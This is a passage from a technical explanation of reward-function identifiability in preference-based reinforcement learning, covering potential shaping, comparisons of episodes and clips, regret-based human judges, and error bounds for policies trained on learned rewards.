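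An environment with three possible episodes shows how much larger the ambiguity can be. From the start state, the action "safe" always leads to a terminal state with a reward of 1. The action "gamble" leads with equal probability to a terminal state with reward 0 or to another with reward 3. Compare this with a second reward function that gives 1.5 instead of 3:

| | Losing the gamble | Playing safe | Winning the gamble | Expected return of gambling |
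|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward function | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Second reward function | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

Both reward functions rank the three episodes in the same order, but gambling is optimal under the first and playing safe is optimal under the second. If the second is true and the learner settles on the first, the agent will gamble and receive 0.75 on average instead of 1. No combination of shaping and scaling can turn one reward function into the other, because the two functions put the middle return at different points between the worst and the best.

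A Boltzmann judge with β = 1 would have revealed the difference, because it prefers winning the gamble to playing safe 88% of the time under the first reward function but only 62% of the time under the second. Skalse and colleagues therefore single out noiseless comparisons as insufficient for finding an optimal policy in some environments with random transitions. If nothing were random and there were a single start state, the agent could choose the top-ranked episode without knowing the sizes of the gaps between episodes.

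### Ranking every conceivable sequence

A later theorem seems to say the opposite. Skalse and Abate consider rewards of the form R(s,a) and a ranking of every conceivable infinite sequence of state-action pairs, including sequences that the environment could never produce. Suppose two reward functions rank all of these sequences in the same way, ties included, and the discount is at least 0.5. Then for some constant a and some positive constant b, every sequence satisfies

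G1 = b × G2 + a

This is the same relation that preferences between lotteries establish, so rankings alone now determine the reward function up to k-initial shaping and positive scaling. The only shaping that remains uses a constant potential. A sequence that repeats the same state and action forever returns R(s,a)/(1 - γ), so the equation implies R1(s,a) = b × R2(s,a) + a(1 - γ). R1 is therefore R2 multiplied by b, with the same number added to every reward, and shaping with a constant potential adds that number. Other potentials are impossible because any state may follow any other in these sequences, and R(s,a) can't depend on which one does.

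The theorem holds because long sequences can substitute for gambles. Take three state-action pairs with rewards 0, 1 and 3, and a discount of 0.5. Repeating the middle pair forever returns 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Alternating between the worst and best pairs, starting with the worst, returns 3 × (0.5 + 0.125 + …) = 3 × 2/3 = 2, so the two sequences tie. If the best reward were 1.5, the alternating sequence would return only 1 and rank lower. The ranking therefore shows where the middle reward lies between the other two, just as the indifference point p did.

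The general proof uses the total discounted weight that each state-action pair receives in a sequence. These weights add up to 1/(1 - γ). If a sequence contains only two pairs, the weight of each is the sum of the discount factors (1, γ, γ² and so on) at the steps where it occurs. Skalse and Abate show that if γ is at least 0.5, a suitable choice of steps can produce any weight from 0 to 1/(1 - γ), so the two pairs can be mixed in any proportion. Two reward functions that agree on all the resulting ties must then have returns related by the equation above.

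With a discount of 0.4, some mixtures are impossible. The first step has weight 1 and all later steps together have weight 0.67, so no pair can have a total weight between 0.67 and 1. Skalse and Abate don't know whether the theorem fails for discounts below 0.5, and they point out that in practice the discount is usually at least 0.9.

The gamble example doesn't contradict the theorem, because it has only three possible episodes. None of them mixes winning and losing in different proportions, so there are no ties from which to infer the sizes of the gaps. Skalse and Abate mention this exception. In a tree-shaped environment where each branch ends in a state with no further reward, a second reward function can transform the returns in any way. If instead every action could lead to every state with positive probability, every sequence would be possible and the theorem would apply.

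They consider the set of all conceivable sequences more relevant, because a reward function that depends on the peculiarities of one environment would no longer produce the same behaviour in another. This is a good argument for reward functions designed by hand. It is weaker for those learned from rankings, because the learner has only the rankings it can collect, and a judge may have no clear opinion about sequences that cannot happen.

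The theorem also limits how a learner can model a judge who dislikes risk. Economists often represent such a person by applying a curved function, such as the logarithm, to the returns, which keeps their order but changes the relative sizes of the gaps between them. If the discount is at least 0.5 and the original returns are not all equal, no reward function R(s,a) can have these transformed values as its returns on all sequences.

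### When the judge has several objectives

A judge may care about several objectives, such as speed and safety in driving. Skalse and Abate proved that a single reward function can reproduce a policy ranking based on several objectives only if a weighted sum of those objectives also reproduces it. If a judge ranks policies by the lower of their speed and safety scores, no single reward function can reproduce the ranking unless the same score is lower for every policy.

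Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, therefore allow the judge to give more answers. The judge may prefer either episode, call them equally good, or call them incomparable because each is better in some respect. The model assigns a score to each answer, and the probability of an answer is proportional to the exponential of its score:

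- first episode better: D/2
- second episode better: -D/2
- equally good: a constant
- incomparable: another constant plus κC

D is the sum over all objectives of the differences between the two episodes. C measures conflict as the square root of the sum of squared deviations of these differences from their average. The number κ describes how sensitive the judge is to conflict. With a single objective and the last two answers ruled out, the model becomes the Boltzmann comparison with β = 1, also known as the Bradley-Terry model.

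Drago and colleagues note the common practice of discarding pairs for which the judge states no preference. Under their model, this doesn't distort the total, because the probability that the judge prefers the first episode is still σ(D) among the remaining answers. But discarding these pairs loses the information about where the objectives conflict.

Even with all four answers and unlimited data, the learner can't fully recover the separate objectives. Drago and colleagues assume that each objective is a weighted sum of known features and that the comparisons cover these features well enough. The data then determine the sum of the objectives for every episode, which is all there is to find if there is only one objective. With two, the learner can't tell which is which, because differences of 3 and -1 give the same D and C as differences of -1 and 3.

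The scale of the conflict is also unknown. Differences of 2 and 0 have the same sum as 3 and -1 but half the conflict, so a judge twice as sensitive to conflict would give the same answers. The learner therefore can't tell whether the first episode is worse in one respect or in none.

With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the same answers. For example, the differences (2, -1, -1) and (0, √3, -√3) both have a sum of 0 and a conflict of √6, although one objective does not differ at all in the second case.

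These ambiguities don't affect a policy that weights all objectives equally, because the data determine the sum of the objectives. With two objectives, any policy optimal for some weighting of the learned objectives is also optimal for some weighting of the true ones. But if the learner overestimates κ, it may miss policies that strongly favor one objective. With three objectives, a policy optimal for very unequal weights on the learned objectives may be only approximately efficient for the true ones, so another policy could be somewhat better on all three.

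## When a judge compares short clips or starts vary

Zero-initial potential shaping adds nothing to the return of a whole episode, but it usually changes the return of a clip, because a clip can begin and end anywhere. In the small environment, the clip from A to T has a return of 2 under the original reward function and 12 under the shaped one.

Comparisons of clips can therefore remove the ambiguity completely. According to Theorem 3.8 of Skalse and colleagues, if a Boltzmann judge with a known β compares all possible clips, the choices determine R on every step except those with probability 0, such as a jump from s0 straight to T. This includes possible steps that no episode reaches, because a clip may begin in a state that no episode visits.

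### One step against nothing

The proof needs only one kind of comparison. An empty clip consists of a state and no steps, so its return is 0. The judge prefers a single step with reward R to the empty clip with probability

P = exp(βR) / (exp(βR) + 1) = σ(βR)

Solving for R gives

R = (1/β) ln(P / (1 - P))

With β = 1, the judge in the small environment prefers the step right over nothing 73% of the time, so the reward for that step is ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1. The judge prefers the step left over nothing exactly half the time, so the reward for that step is 0.

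Comparing two steps also distinguishes the original reward function from the shaped one. Under the original, the judge prefers the step from A to T over the step from B to T with probability σ(2) = 0.88. Under the shaped function, the reward gap is 12 + 5 = 17, so the judge picks the step from B only about once in 24 million comparisons. For whole episodes, both functions gave a probability of 0.69.

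This precision again comes from the judge's mistakes. If the judge makes no mistakes, Theorem 3.10 only bounds the ambiguity. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant never changes the ranking of clips. Any change that preserves the ranking must keep the possible steps in the same order of reward and leave zero rewards at zero.

The ambiguity between these limits depends on the environment. Suppose an agent stays in one state and can choose between two actions with rewards 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice ties with taking the second once, and only scaling preserves the tie. If a single step has a positive reward and all later steps have 0, any other positive reward gives the same ranking. In the small environment, a noiseless judge can already rule out the shaped function, because moving left ties with the empty clip under the original rewards but loses to it under the shaped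 ones.

### Clips of equal length

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) popularised learning from clips. People choose between two clips, and an algorithm fits a reward function by treating their choices as Boltzmann comparisons of the clips' returns. Later work, including *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022), often assumes that both clips have the same length, which rules out the comparison with an empty clip.

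Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of such limits open, but we can work it out in some cases. If all clips have one step, each preference frequency gives the difference between two rewards, so the learner knows R up to a constant c added to every step.

The same holds for clips of n steps if the discount γ is between 0 and 1 and the environment has finitely many states, none of them terminal. Let D be an undetectable change to the rewards. It changes the return of every n-step clip by the same amount, and subtracting a suitable constant from D makes this amount 0. Then, in any n + 1 consecutive steps, the discounted total of D is 0 over the first n steps and also over the last n. Comparing the two totals shows that D on the last step equals D on the first divided by γ^n. If D were not 0 on some step, its size would grow without bound as the agent moved on, which is impossible with finitely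 many possible steps. So D is 0 after the subtraction, which means the original change was a constant.

Without discounting, the argument fails. If an agent alternates between x and y, every two-step clip contains one step in each direction, so adding 1 to the reward for one step and subtracting 1 from the other doesn't change the clip's total reward. Terminal states can also increase the ambiguity. In the small environment, the only two-step clips are the two whole episodes, so comparing them leaves three of the four dimensions unknown, while comparing one-step clips leaves one unknown.

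If episodes vary in length, this constant can change the optimal policy. Knox and colleagues give the example of a grid where the agent receives a reward of −1 at each step until it reaches a goal. If the learner adds 2 to every reward, the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. They report that this problem arose dramatically in their experiments, and suggest that it may partly explain why researchers often make every episode last a fixed time. Comparing a one-step clip with a two-step clip would reveal the constant, because adding c to every reward changes the gap between their returns by γc.

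Without noise, equally long clips can mislead the learner even when no constant is involved. In a case like one that Knox and colleagues construct, an agent can end the task in one step with a reward of −3 or take a two-step detour. The detour is better if each of its steps has a reward of −1, and the direct route is better if each has a reward of −2. But a judge who compares single steps without mistakes gives the same answers in both cases, because every step of the detour has a higher reward than the direct step.

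### Episodes that start in different places

Adding start states also reduces the ambiguity. Making a reachable state a start state forces its potential to be 0, which removes one dimension from the kernel. In the 10 by 10 grid without wind, making half of the 98 intermediate cells start states reduces the kernel from 98 dimensions to 49. If every reachable state is a start state, exact returns determine the reward of every reachable step.

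The learner can then calculate each reward directly. Whatever follows the first step of an episode is itself an episode, so

R(s,a,s') = G(whole episode) - γG(rest)

If A can be a start state, the learner sees that the episode from A returns 2. The step left must therefore have a reward of 1.8 - 0.9 × 2 = 0.

Boltzmann comparisons still leave one constant undetermined, as long as no episode starts in a terminal state. This constant is the value k that the potential takes at every non-terminal state. In the small environment, k = -1 adds 0.1 to the steps left and right and 1 to the two last steps, which raises every return by 1. This change is potential shaping, so it doesn't affect the optimal policy.

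Additional start states help only if the judge compares episodes that start in different states. Otherwise, the potentials at A and B remain free.

### Several discounts

A learner could also collect returns for the same rewards under several discounts, for example from an evaluator who calculates both a short-sighted and a far-sighted total. In the small environment, the left episode returns 1.8 with a discount of 0.9 and 1.2 with a discount of 0.6. Only the second reward is discounted, so it must be (1.8 - 1.2)/(0.9 - 0.6) = 2, and the first must be 0. With the lower discount, the shaped function would return -9 + 0.6 × 12 = -1.8 rather than 1.2.

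Two discounts are not enough for a chain of three steps. Adding 0.54 to the first reward, subtracting 1.5 from the second and adding 1 to the third leaves both returns unchanged:

- discount 0.9: 0.54 - 1.5 × 0.9 + 0.81 = 0
- discount 0.6: 0.54 - 1.5 × 0.6 + 0.36 = 0

At discount γ, the reward change alters the return by γ² - 1.5γ + 0.54 = (γ - 0.9)(γ - 0.6), which is zero only at the two discounts in the data. The reward change is zero-initial potential shaping at both discounts, but with different potentials. The third state has potential -1 in both cases, while the second has potential 0.6 when γ = 0.9 and 0.9 when γ = 0.6.

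A third discount would determine all three rewards, and a chain of n steps needs n discounts. The scores must be very accurate, though. With a third discount of 0.75, this change alters the return by only 0.0225, which rounding to one decimal place could hide.

Environments with more connections may need fewer discounts. Suppose that any state can follow any other and that none is terminal. A change that is undetectable under discounts γ1 and γ2 must be zero-initial shaping under both, with potentials Φ1 and Φ2. For every step, therefore,

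γ1Φ1(s') - γ2Φ2(s') = Φ1(s) - Φ2(s)

The left side depends only on s' and the right side only on s, so both must equal a constant. The constant is 0 because both potentials are 0 at the start. The two potentials are therefore equal. Since γ1 and γ2 differ, both potentials must be 0 everywhere, so two discounts determine every reward.

The learner also needs to know which discount the data use. As Knox and colleagues point out, the discount doesn't affect comparisons of one-step clips, so the learner can't infer it from them. Even a learner that knows all four rewards in the small environment needs the discount to tell which direction is better. With a discount of 0.4 instead of 0.9, going left returns only 0.8 and is worse than going right.

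### Several environments

Returns from several environments may do little to reduce the ambiguity. The shaping terms cancel along any trajectory, so a zero-initial potential preserves returns whatever the transitions are. If the environments share their start states, terminal states and discount, the same shaping preserves returns in all of them, even when their layouts differ.

A new layout can help if the reward depends only on the state and the action. Suppose a second environment swaps the two actions, so left leads to B and right leads to A. Going left now returns 0 under the original rewards and -9 - 0.9 × 5 = -13.5 under the shaped rewards, so the learner can tell the two reward functions apart. The ambiguity falls from two dimensions to one. The learner still can't detect adding 0.9x to both actions at s0 and subtracting x at both A and B. If rewards also depend on the next state,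 going left from s0 to B and going right from s0 to A have their own unknown rewards, and the old ambiguity remains.

Skalse and colleagues cite Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), who observed that combining demonstrations from several tasks also reduces the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues' tasks can differ in their environment or only in their discount factor.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers rewards that are weighted sums of features. Feedback about a pair of trajectories constrains the weights only along the difference between the trajectories' feature totals. If a second environment has differences that no combination of those in the first can produce, then some wrong set of weights fits all possible feedback from the first environment but not the feedback from both.

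Larian and colleagues also developed an algorithm that selects environments with complementary information and then the feedback to collect in them. To test it, they generated 50 small grids with the same reward weights and held out ten. Comparisons from about six grids on average were enough to learn rewards that led to optimal behaviour on the held-out grids. The same number of randomly chosen queries gave clearly worse results. Because the teacher knew the true weights, these tests show which questions are worth asking but not how a learner without that knowledge could find them.

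Their analysis also shows why it helps to let a judge compare trajectories with different starts. With only five queries, demonstrations narrowed the possible weights more than comparisons did, because each demonstration implies many preferences. With unlimited data, comparisons were more informative because they can rank any two trajectories, while a demonstration only shows that a trajectory is at least as good as others from the same start state.

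### Do people add up the rewards in a clip?

Theorem 3.8 assumes that judges compare clips by their returns. Knox and colleagues, who call these partial returns, doubt that people do this. In their grid example, each step gives a reward of -1. One clip shows an agent taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both have a partial return of -2, so a judge who adds up rewards has no preference, but Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers will prefer the clip that moves towards the goal.

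They propose that people judge by regret, which measures how much an agent loses by acting suboptimally during the clip. Without discounting or random transitions, it is

regret = V*(s_0) - (G(clip) + V*(s_n))

where V* is the expected return of an optimal policy. The clip towards the goal has a regret of 0 and the clip away from it has a regret of 4. If transitions are random, the regret of each step is V*(s) - Q*(s,a), so good or bad luck doesn't count. The judge then makes a Boltzmann comparison and favors the clip with the lower regret.

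Potential shaping lowers V*(s) and Q*(s,a) by the same amount, Φ(s), so it leaves regret unchanged. The table gives the probability that each kind of judge prefers the first clip, with β = 1.

| Comparison | Judge of returns, original rewards | Judge of returns, shaped rewards | Judge of regret, either rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to T over B to T | 0.88 | almost 1 | 0.5 |
| step left over step right | 0.27 | almost 0 | 0.69 |
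| left episode over right episode | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The judge who compares regret has no preference between the steps from A and B, because the agent had no better option in either state. This judge prefers the step left to the step right because left leads to the better episode, even though its immediate reward is smaller.

If people judge by regret, their choices between clips therefore reveal nothing about shaping. The choices do reveal the optimal advantage, Q*(s,a) - V*(s), which is the negative of the regret of a single step. Lemma C.1 of Skalse and colleagues shows that the optimal advantage determines R up to successor redistribution (any change that preserves the expected reward of every state-action pair) and potential shaping with any potential.

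Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is "identifiable" in the weaker sense that unlimited comparisons determine the set of optimal policies. This holds even when the judge makes no mistakes, which is not true of the partial return model.

To find out which model describes people better, the researchers recruited subjects on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge a delivery game on a 10 by 10 grid. A van earned 50 for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Each move subtracted 1 or 2, depending on the road surface, while coins added 1 and roadblocks subtracted 1. The subjects learned the rules, played practice episodes and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After they removed the data of people who seemed to misunderstand the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects.

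The researchers scored each model by its cross-entropy loss, the average of -ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the subject's actual answer. On data not used for fitting, the loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 54%, 57% and 50%. Regret predicts people's choices better, but both models leave much of the variation in those choices unexplained.

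There is also more direct evidence that people consider where a clip leads. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, subjects tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's prospects more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. The study covers only one game, and its training stage taught subjects what good driving looks like, which may have encouraged them to judge by regret. But the researchers deliberately made the best route hard to see from most cells, which should have made judging by regret more difficult.

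The regret and partial-return models both led to near-optimal driving with large training sets, but the regret model succeeded more often with small ones. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help the partial-return model. Without that batch, its policy did worse than random driving.

### Learning with the wrong model of the judge

Suppose people judge by regret but the learner assumes that they add up rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, show that the learner then approximates the optimal advantage and treats it as the reward function. In a deterministic environment, the optimal advantage of a step is

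R(s,a,s') + γV*(s') - V*(s)

This is potential shaping with Φ = V*, the potential that Klassen said would make learning easy.

If the learner infers the advantages exactly, mistaking them for rewards doesn't harm policy optimisation. The best action in every state has a reward of 0 and all others have negative rewards, so the same actions are optimal whatever the discount. Knox and colleagues see this as a reason why the partial-return assumption works so well in practice despite describing people poorly.

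Errors in the estimates can spoil this result. If the learner assigns 0.1 instead of 0 to each step around a loop, an agent that doesn't discount can collect unlimited reward by circling forever and never finish its task. Comparisons of equally long clips can't correct the error if the learner has added 0.1 to every step. Knox and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the action with the highest learned advantage in each state instead of training a policy on the advantages as if they were rewards. A constant added to every step doesn't affect that choice.

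Another approach is to change how people judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes training procedures and interfaces that encourage people to follow a chosen preference model, such as partial return or regret. Judges who learned to add up rewards could supply the information that Theorem 3.8 requires.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) instead uses comparisons of whole trajectories, to reduce the problems that a wrong model of human preferences can cause. If transitions are deterministic and two episodes begin in the same state and end in terminal states, their regrets differ by the same amount as their returns, with the opposite sign. Both models then predict the same choices, as in the last row of the table. The paper's experiments generated preferences from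 the Boltzmann model, so they don't test how people judge trajectories.

Comparing whole episodes makes the learner less dependent on having the right model of the judge, but it brings back the shaping ambiguity that short clips could have removed. The same trade-off arises when the start state varies. An episode that starts in A returns 2 and the left episode from s0 returns 1.8, so a judge who compares returns prefers the episode from A 55% of the time. Both episodes have a regret of 0, so a judge who compares regret has no preference. The learner therefore has to know which kind of judge it has before it can use the answer.

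## When a policy is trained on the learned reward

After finding a reward function that fits the data, a learner usually trains a policy on that function. If the policy trains in the environment that produced the data, and training finds the best policy, the choice among the reward functions that fit makes no difference. But the choice can matter if the returns are slightly wrong or training stops before it finds the best policy.

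### What shaping does to each policy

Lemma B.1 of Skalse and colleagues lists the effects of potential shaping on any policy π, whether or not it is optimal:

- V'_π(s) = V_π(s) - Φ(s)
- Q'_π(s,a) = Q_π(s,a) - Φ(s)
- A'_π(s,a) = A_π(s,a)
- J'(π) = J(π) - E[Φ(s_0)]

The advantage A_π = Q_π - V_π measures how much better action a is than the policy's usual behaviour in state s, and J(π) is the policy's expected return.

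The first two lines follow from the earlier result on returns, and the two changes cancel in the advantage. J is the average of V over the start states, so it falls by their average potential. This drop is the same for every policy because a policy can't influence where an episode starts.

For example, suppose a policy in the small environment chooses between the two actions at s0 with equal probability. Its expected return is 1.4 and the return from going left is 1.8, so going left has an advantage of 1.8 - 1.4 = 0.4. A potential of 3 at s0 lowers both returns by 3, to -1.6 and -1.2, so the advantage is still 0.4.

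The potential can even differ between start states. This can reverse a judge's preference between two episodes, but not between two policies. If half of all episodes start in a state with potential 3 and the rest in one with potential 0, shaping lowers every policy's expected return by 1.5.

A mask that changes the reward only on unreachable steps is harmless too, since no policy takes those steps. Exact returns therefore determine the expected return of every policy, and Boltzmann comparisons with a known β determine it up to a constant shared by all policies.

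### Training that rewards randomness

Many algorithms also reward a policy for keeping its behaviour random, which helps it to explore. At each step they add α times the entropy of the policy's action probabilities, where entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. The best policy then picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q_soft(s,a)/α), where Q_soft satisfies

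V_soft(s) = α ln Σ_a exp(Q_soft(s,a)/α)

Q_soft(s,a) = E[R(s,a,s') + γV_soft(s')]

Lemma B.2 of Skalse and colleagues shows that shaping lowers Q_soft(s,a) by Φ(s) as well. To check this, lower every Q_soft(s,a) by Φ(s). The first equation then lowers V_soft(s) by Φ(s). Putting the shaped reward and the lowered values into the second equation gives

R'(s,a,s') + γ(V_soft(s') - Φ(s')) = R(s,a,s') + γV_soft(s') - Φ(s)

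The lowered values therefore satisfy both equations for the shaped reward function. These equations have only one solution, so the lowered values are the new soft values. The values of all actions in a state fall by the same amount, so the action probabilities don't change.

Scaling the rewards does change the trained policy. In the small environment with α = 1, the policy goes left with probability σ(0.8) = 0.69. Doubling all the rewards raises this to σ(1.6) = 0.83. If the judge's reliability is unknown, the learner can't determine the scale of the rewards. It can still find an optimal policy, but not the right amount of randomness for a given α.

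### Which changes preserve the ranking of policies

Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, when every state is reachable, two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and successor redistribution turns one into the other.

Shaping adds the same constant to every policy's expected return, scaling multiplies it by a positive constant, and successor redistribution does not change it.

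For the other direction, write the expected return as a weighted sum of rewards. The weight of each step is the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take it. In the small environment, a policy that goes left with probability p has weights p, 1 - p, 0.9p and 0.9(1 - p). *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that the weights of all policies that give every action a positive probability form an open region of a flat space, with no holes or missing directions around any point. If two weighted sums rank every point in such a region in the same way, one must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant:

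J2(π) = c × J1(π) + b

Now consider the reward function D = R2 - cR1. It gives every policy the same expected return b, so no action can be better than another in any state. All actions in s therefore have the same value V_D(s), and

V_D(s) = E[D(s,a,s') + γV_D(s')]

If we set Φ = -V_D, this becomes

E[D(s,a,s')] = E[γΦ(s') - Φ(s)]

On average over next states, D equals a shaping term. Any remaining difference is successor redistribution, which completes the proof.

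Skalse and Abate's theorem also shows that return data add little to the policy order in a simple environment. If transitions are deterministic, successor redistribution affects only impossible steps. If there is also a single start state, every potential is k-initial. The policy order then determines every episode's return up to an added constant and a positive scale factor, both shared by all episodes. In the 10 by 10 grid without wind, the exact returns determine 260 independent combinations of rewards, and the policy order determines all but two of them.

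With random transitions, exact returns contain much more than the policy order needs, because they also reveal successor redistribution.

### Preserving only the best policies

Someone who wants an optimal policy can tolerate more ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues describe all the changes that preserve the set of optimal policies (Theorem 3.2). One can choose any new value ψ(s) for each state and then assign rewards so that the optimal actions achieve this value and all other actions fall short of it:

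E[R2(s,a,s') + γψ(s')] ≤ ψ(s), with equality exactly for the actions that are optimal under R1

How far the other actions fall short of the best one doesn't affect which action is optimal. Suppose an agent chooses once between three actions with rewards 3, 2 and 0. Changing the rewards to 3, 0 and 2 leaves the first action optimal but reverses the order of the other two. Changing them to 3, 1 and 0 instead keeps the actions in order but still changes the order of policies. A policy that chooses the first or third action with equal probability has an expected return of 1.5, which is worse than always choosing the second action under the original rewards, but better under the new ones.

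Skalse and colleagues suggest that preserving the order of all policies may be prudent, because practical algorithms often fail to find the best one. For example, three actions might have true rewards of 3, 2 and 0 but learned rewards of 3, 0 and 2. If training never discovers the first action, the agent will settle for the third and receive a true reward of 0 instead of the 2 it would get from the second.

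This distinction disappears for a designer who wants to add the same extra reward F to any task in an environment without knowing the task's own rewards. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that F preserves the optimal policies of every task exactly when it preserves the policy order of every task. One of those tasks has a reward of 0 everywhere, so all its policies are optimal. If adding F keeps them all optimal, F must give every policy the same expected return. Adding F to any other task then shifts every policy's expected return equally, which preserves their order.

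The table shows what several kinds of unlimited data determine in a fixed environment.

| Data | Expected returns of policies | Optimal policies | Entropy-regularised policy for a given α |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact episode returns | exactly | yes | yes |
| Boltzmann comparisons of episodes, β known | up to a constant | yes | yes |
| Boltzmann comparisons of episodes, β unknown | up to a constant and a positive factor | yes | no |
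| perfect choices between lotteries over episodes | up to a constant and a positive factor | yes | no |
| noiseless ranking of episodes | not in general | not always | not always |

### When the returns are slightly wrong

With limited data, the learned returns will contain errors. Suppose that for some constant c, the learned return G' of every possible episode satisfies

|G' - G - c| ≤ ε

Averaging over episodes gives |J'(π) - J(π) - c| ≤ ε for every policy π. Let π* be optimal under the true reward function and π' under the learned one. Then

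J(π') ≥ J'(π') - c - ε ≥ J'(π*) - c - ε ≥ J(π*) - 2ε

The first and last steps use the error bound, and the middle one holds because π' is the best policy under the learned reward function. Training on the learned reward function therefore loses at most 2ε in expected return. If training finds only a policy within δ of the best learned return, the loss is at most 2ε + δ.

The small environment shows that the bound can't be improved. If the learned return is 0.4 too low for the left episode and 0.4 too high for the right episode, both learned returns are 1.4. The agent may then go right, which lowers its true return by 0.8, exactly 2ε. With any smaller ε, it would still go left.

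Errors in individual rewards are a poor guide to how much return the policy loses. In the small environment, the shaped reward differs from the original by up to 10 on a single step, but ε is 0. Small errors can also add up. If each reward is off by at most 0.1 and the discount is 0.9, the return of an endless episode can be off by 0.1/(1 - 0.9) = 1, so the bound on the lost return is 2.

*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) contains a similar result for an agent that sees a context and makes one decision. The largest estimation error over the available actions bounds the agent's loss. An unknown constant for each context doesn't affect the choice, so it drops out. Likewise, the constant c above could differ between start states.

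### Low average error is not enough

The 2ε bound holds only if the error is small on every possible episode. Learners usually measure the average error on their data instead, which can be small even if the error on a rare episode is large.

Suppose 999 out of 1,000 episodes in the data go left, and the learner predicts their return exactly. For the one episode that goes right, it predicts a return of 11 instead of 1. The average error is only 10/1,000 = 0.01, but a policy trained on this reward function will always go right and lose 0.8 in true return. Because training maximizes the learned return, it's particularly likely to find episodes whose returns the learner has overestimated.

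*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a sufficiently low average error in the learned reward function guarantees low regret, where regret is how far the trained policy's expected return falls short of the best policy's. But for any fixed level of average error, there are data distributions on which a learned reward function can achieve that error and still lead to high regret. The paper shows that similar problems remain when training penalises policies for moving too far from a reference policy.

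A calculation shows how both of their results can be true. If every possible episode makes up at least a fraction q of the data and the average error is e, the error on any one episode is at most e/q. The loss is then at most 2e/q, which shrinks with e. But q may be tiny. If an agent makes 20 choices between two actions, there are over a million possible episodes, so at least one makes up less than a millionth of the data. This bound then guarantees a loss of at most 0.1 only if the average error is below one 20-millionth.

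More data may not help if they cover the same episodes. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) gives an example in which a learner asks a Boltzmann judge one question n - 1 times and another once. The judge answers the second question wrongly with probability at least 0.26. If that happens, the reward function that best fits the answers can lead to the wrong choice. The expected loss stays above 0.1 however large n becomes.

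One remedy is pessimism, which means choosing the policy with the highest lower confidence bound instead of the highest estimate. If the learner estimates a return of 11 ± 12 for going right and 1.8 ± 0.1 for going left, the lower bounds are -1 and 1.7, so it goes left. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that the loss then depends only on how far the lower bound underestimates the optimal policy's return. Here that gap is 0.1. The learner needs good data about the optimal policy, but not about every alternative.

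Pessimism can make the undetermined constant matter again. If the learner has only comparisons, it can estimate how much better right is than left, say 9.2 ± 12, but not the return of either. If it measures returns relative to the left episode, the lower bounds are 0 for left and -2.8 for right, so it goes left. If it measures them relative to the right episode, the lower bounds are -21.2 for left and 0 for right, so it goes right. Both references fit the comparisons equally well, so a pessimistic learner needs a sensible one, such as behaviour that is common in the data and known to be acceptable.

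### When training doesn't look far enough ahead

Even with perfect returns, the choice between equivalent reward functions matters if training is not ideal. In the small environment, an agent that picks the action with the largest immediate reward goes right under the original rewards, because 1 is more than 0. It also goes right under the shaped rewards, because 5.5 is more than -9.

A potential of 2 at A and 0 everywhere else gives the step left a reward of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The step right still has a reward of 1, and both last steps have a reward of 0. The returns are again 1.8 and 1, but this agent goes left.

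Many agents look further ahead but use a discount factor lower than the true one to make learning easier. Whether they choose the correct actions also depends on the potential.

| Potential at s0, A and B | Immediate rewards for left and right | Choice of an agent that looks one step ahead | Discounts for which left is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 and 1 | right | above 0.5 |
| 0, -10, 5 | -9 and 5.5 | right | above 0.85 |
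| 0, 2, 0 | 1.8 and 1 | left | all |

In general, an agent that looks one step ahead goes left if the potential at A exceeds the potential at B by more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Exact returns contain no information about this difference, so success depends on which of the fitting reward functions the learner happens to choose.

The potential of 2 at A works because it equals the value of A. If the potential equals the optimal value at every state except the start, the average immediate reward for an action at the start equals that action's optimal Q-value. The agent no longer needs to look ahead, because the immediate reward already accounts for future rewards.

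### Shaping as a first guess

The same choice affects how quickly an agent learns, even if it looks as far ahead as it should. Wiewiora proved this connection for Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s,a) for every state and action. After a step from s to s' with reward r, it changes the estimate by

η(r + γ max Q(s',a') - Q(s,a))

where η is the learning rate and the maximum is over actions a' in s'.

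A learner that receives shaping rewards and starts with estimates Q_0(s,a) makes the same updates as one that receives only the original rewards and starts with Q_0(s,a) + Φ(s), provided both have the same experience. If both have changed their estimates equally so far, the second learner's estimates are still higher by Φ at each state. On the next step, from s to s', the shaping reward adds γΦ(s') - Φ(s) to the first learner's update. The second learner's update contains the same terms because its maximum at s', which is discounted by γ, is higher by Φ(s'), and its current estimate, which is subtracted, is higher by Φ(s). Both learners therefore make the same change on this step and, by induction, on every step.

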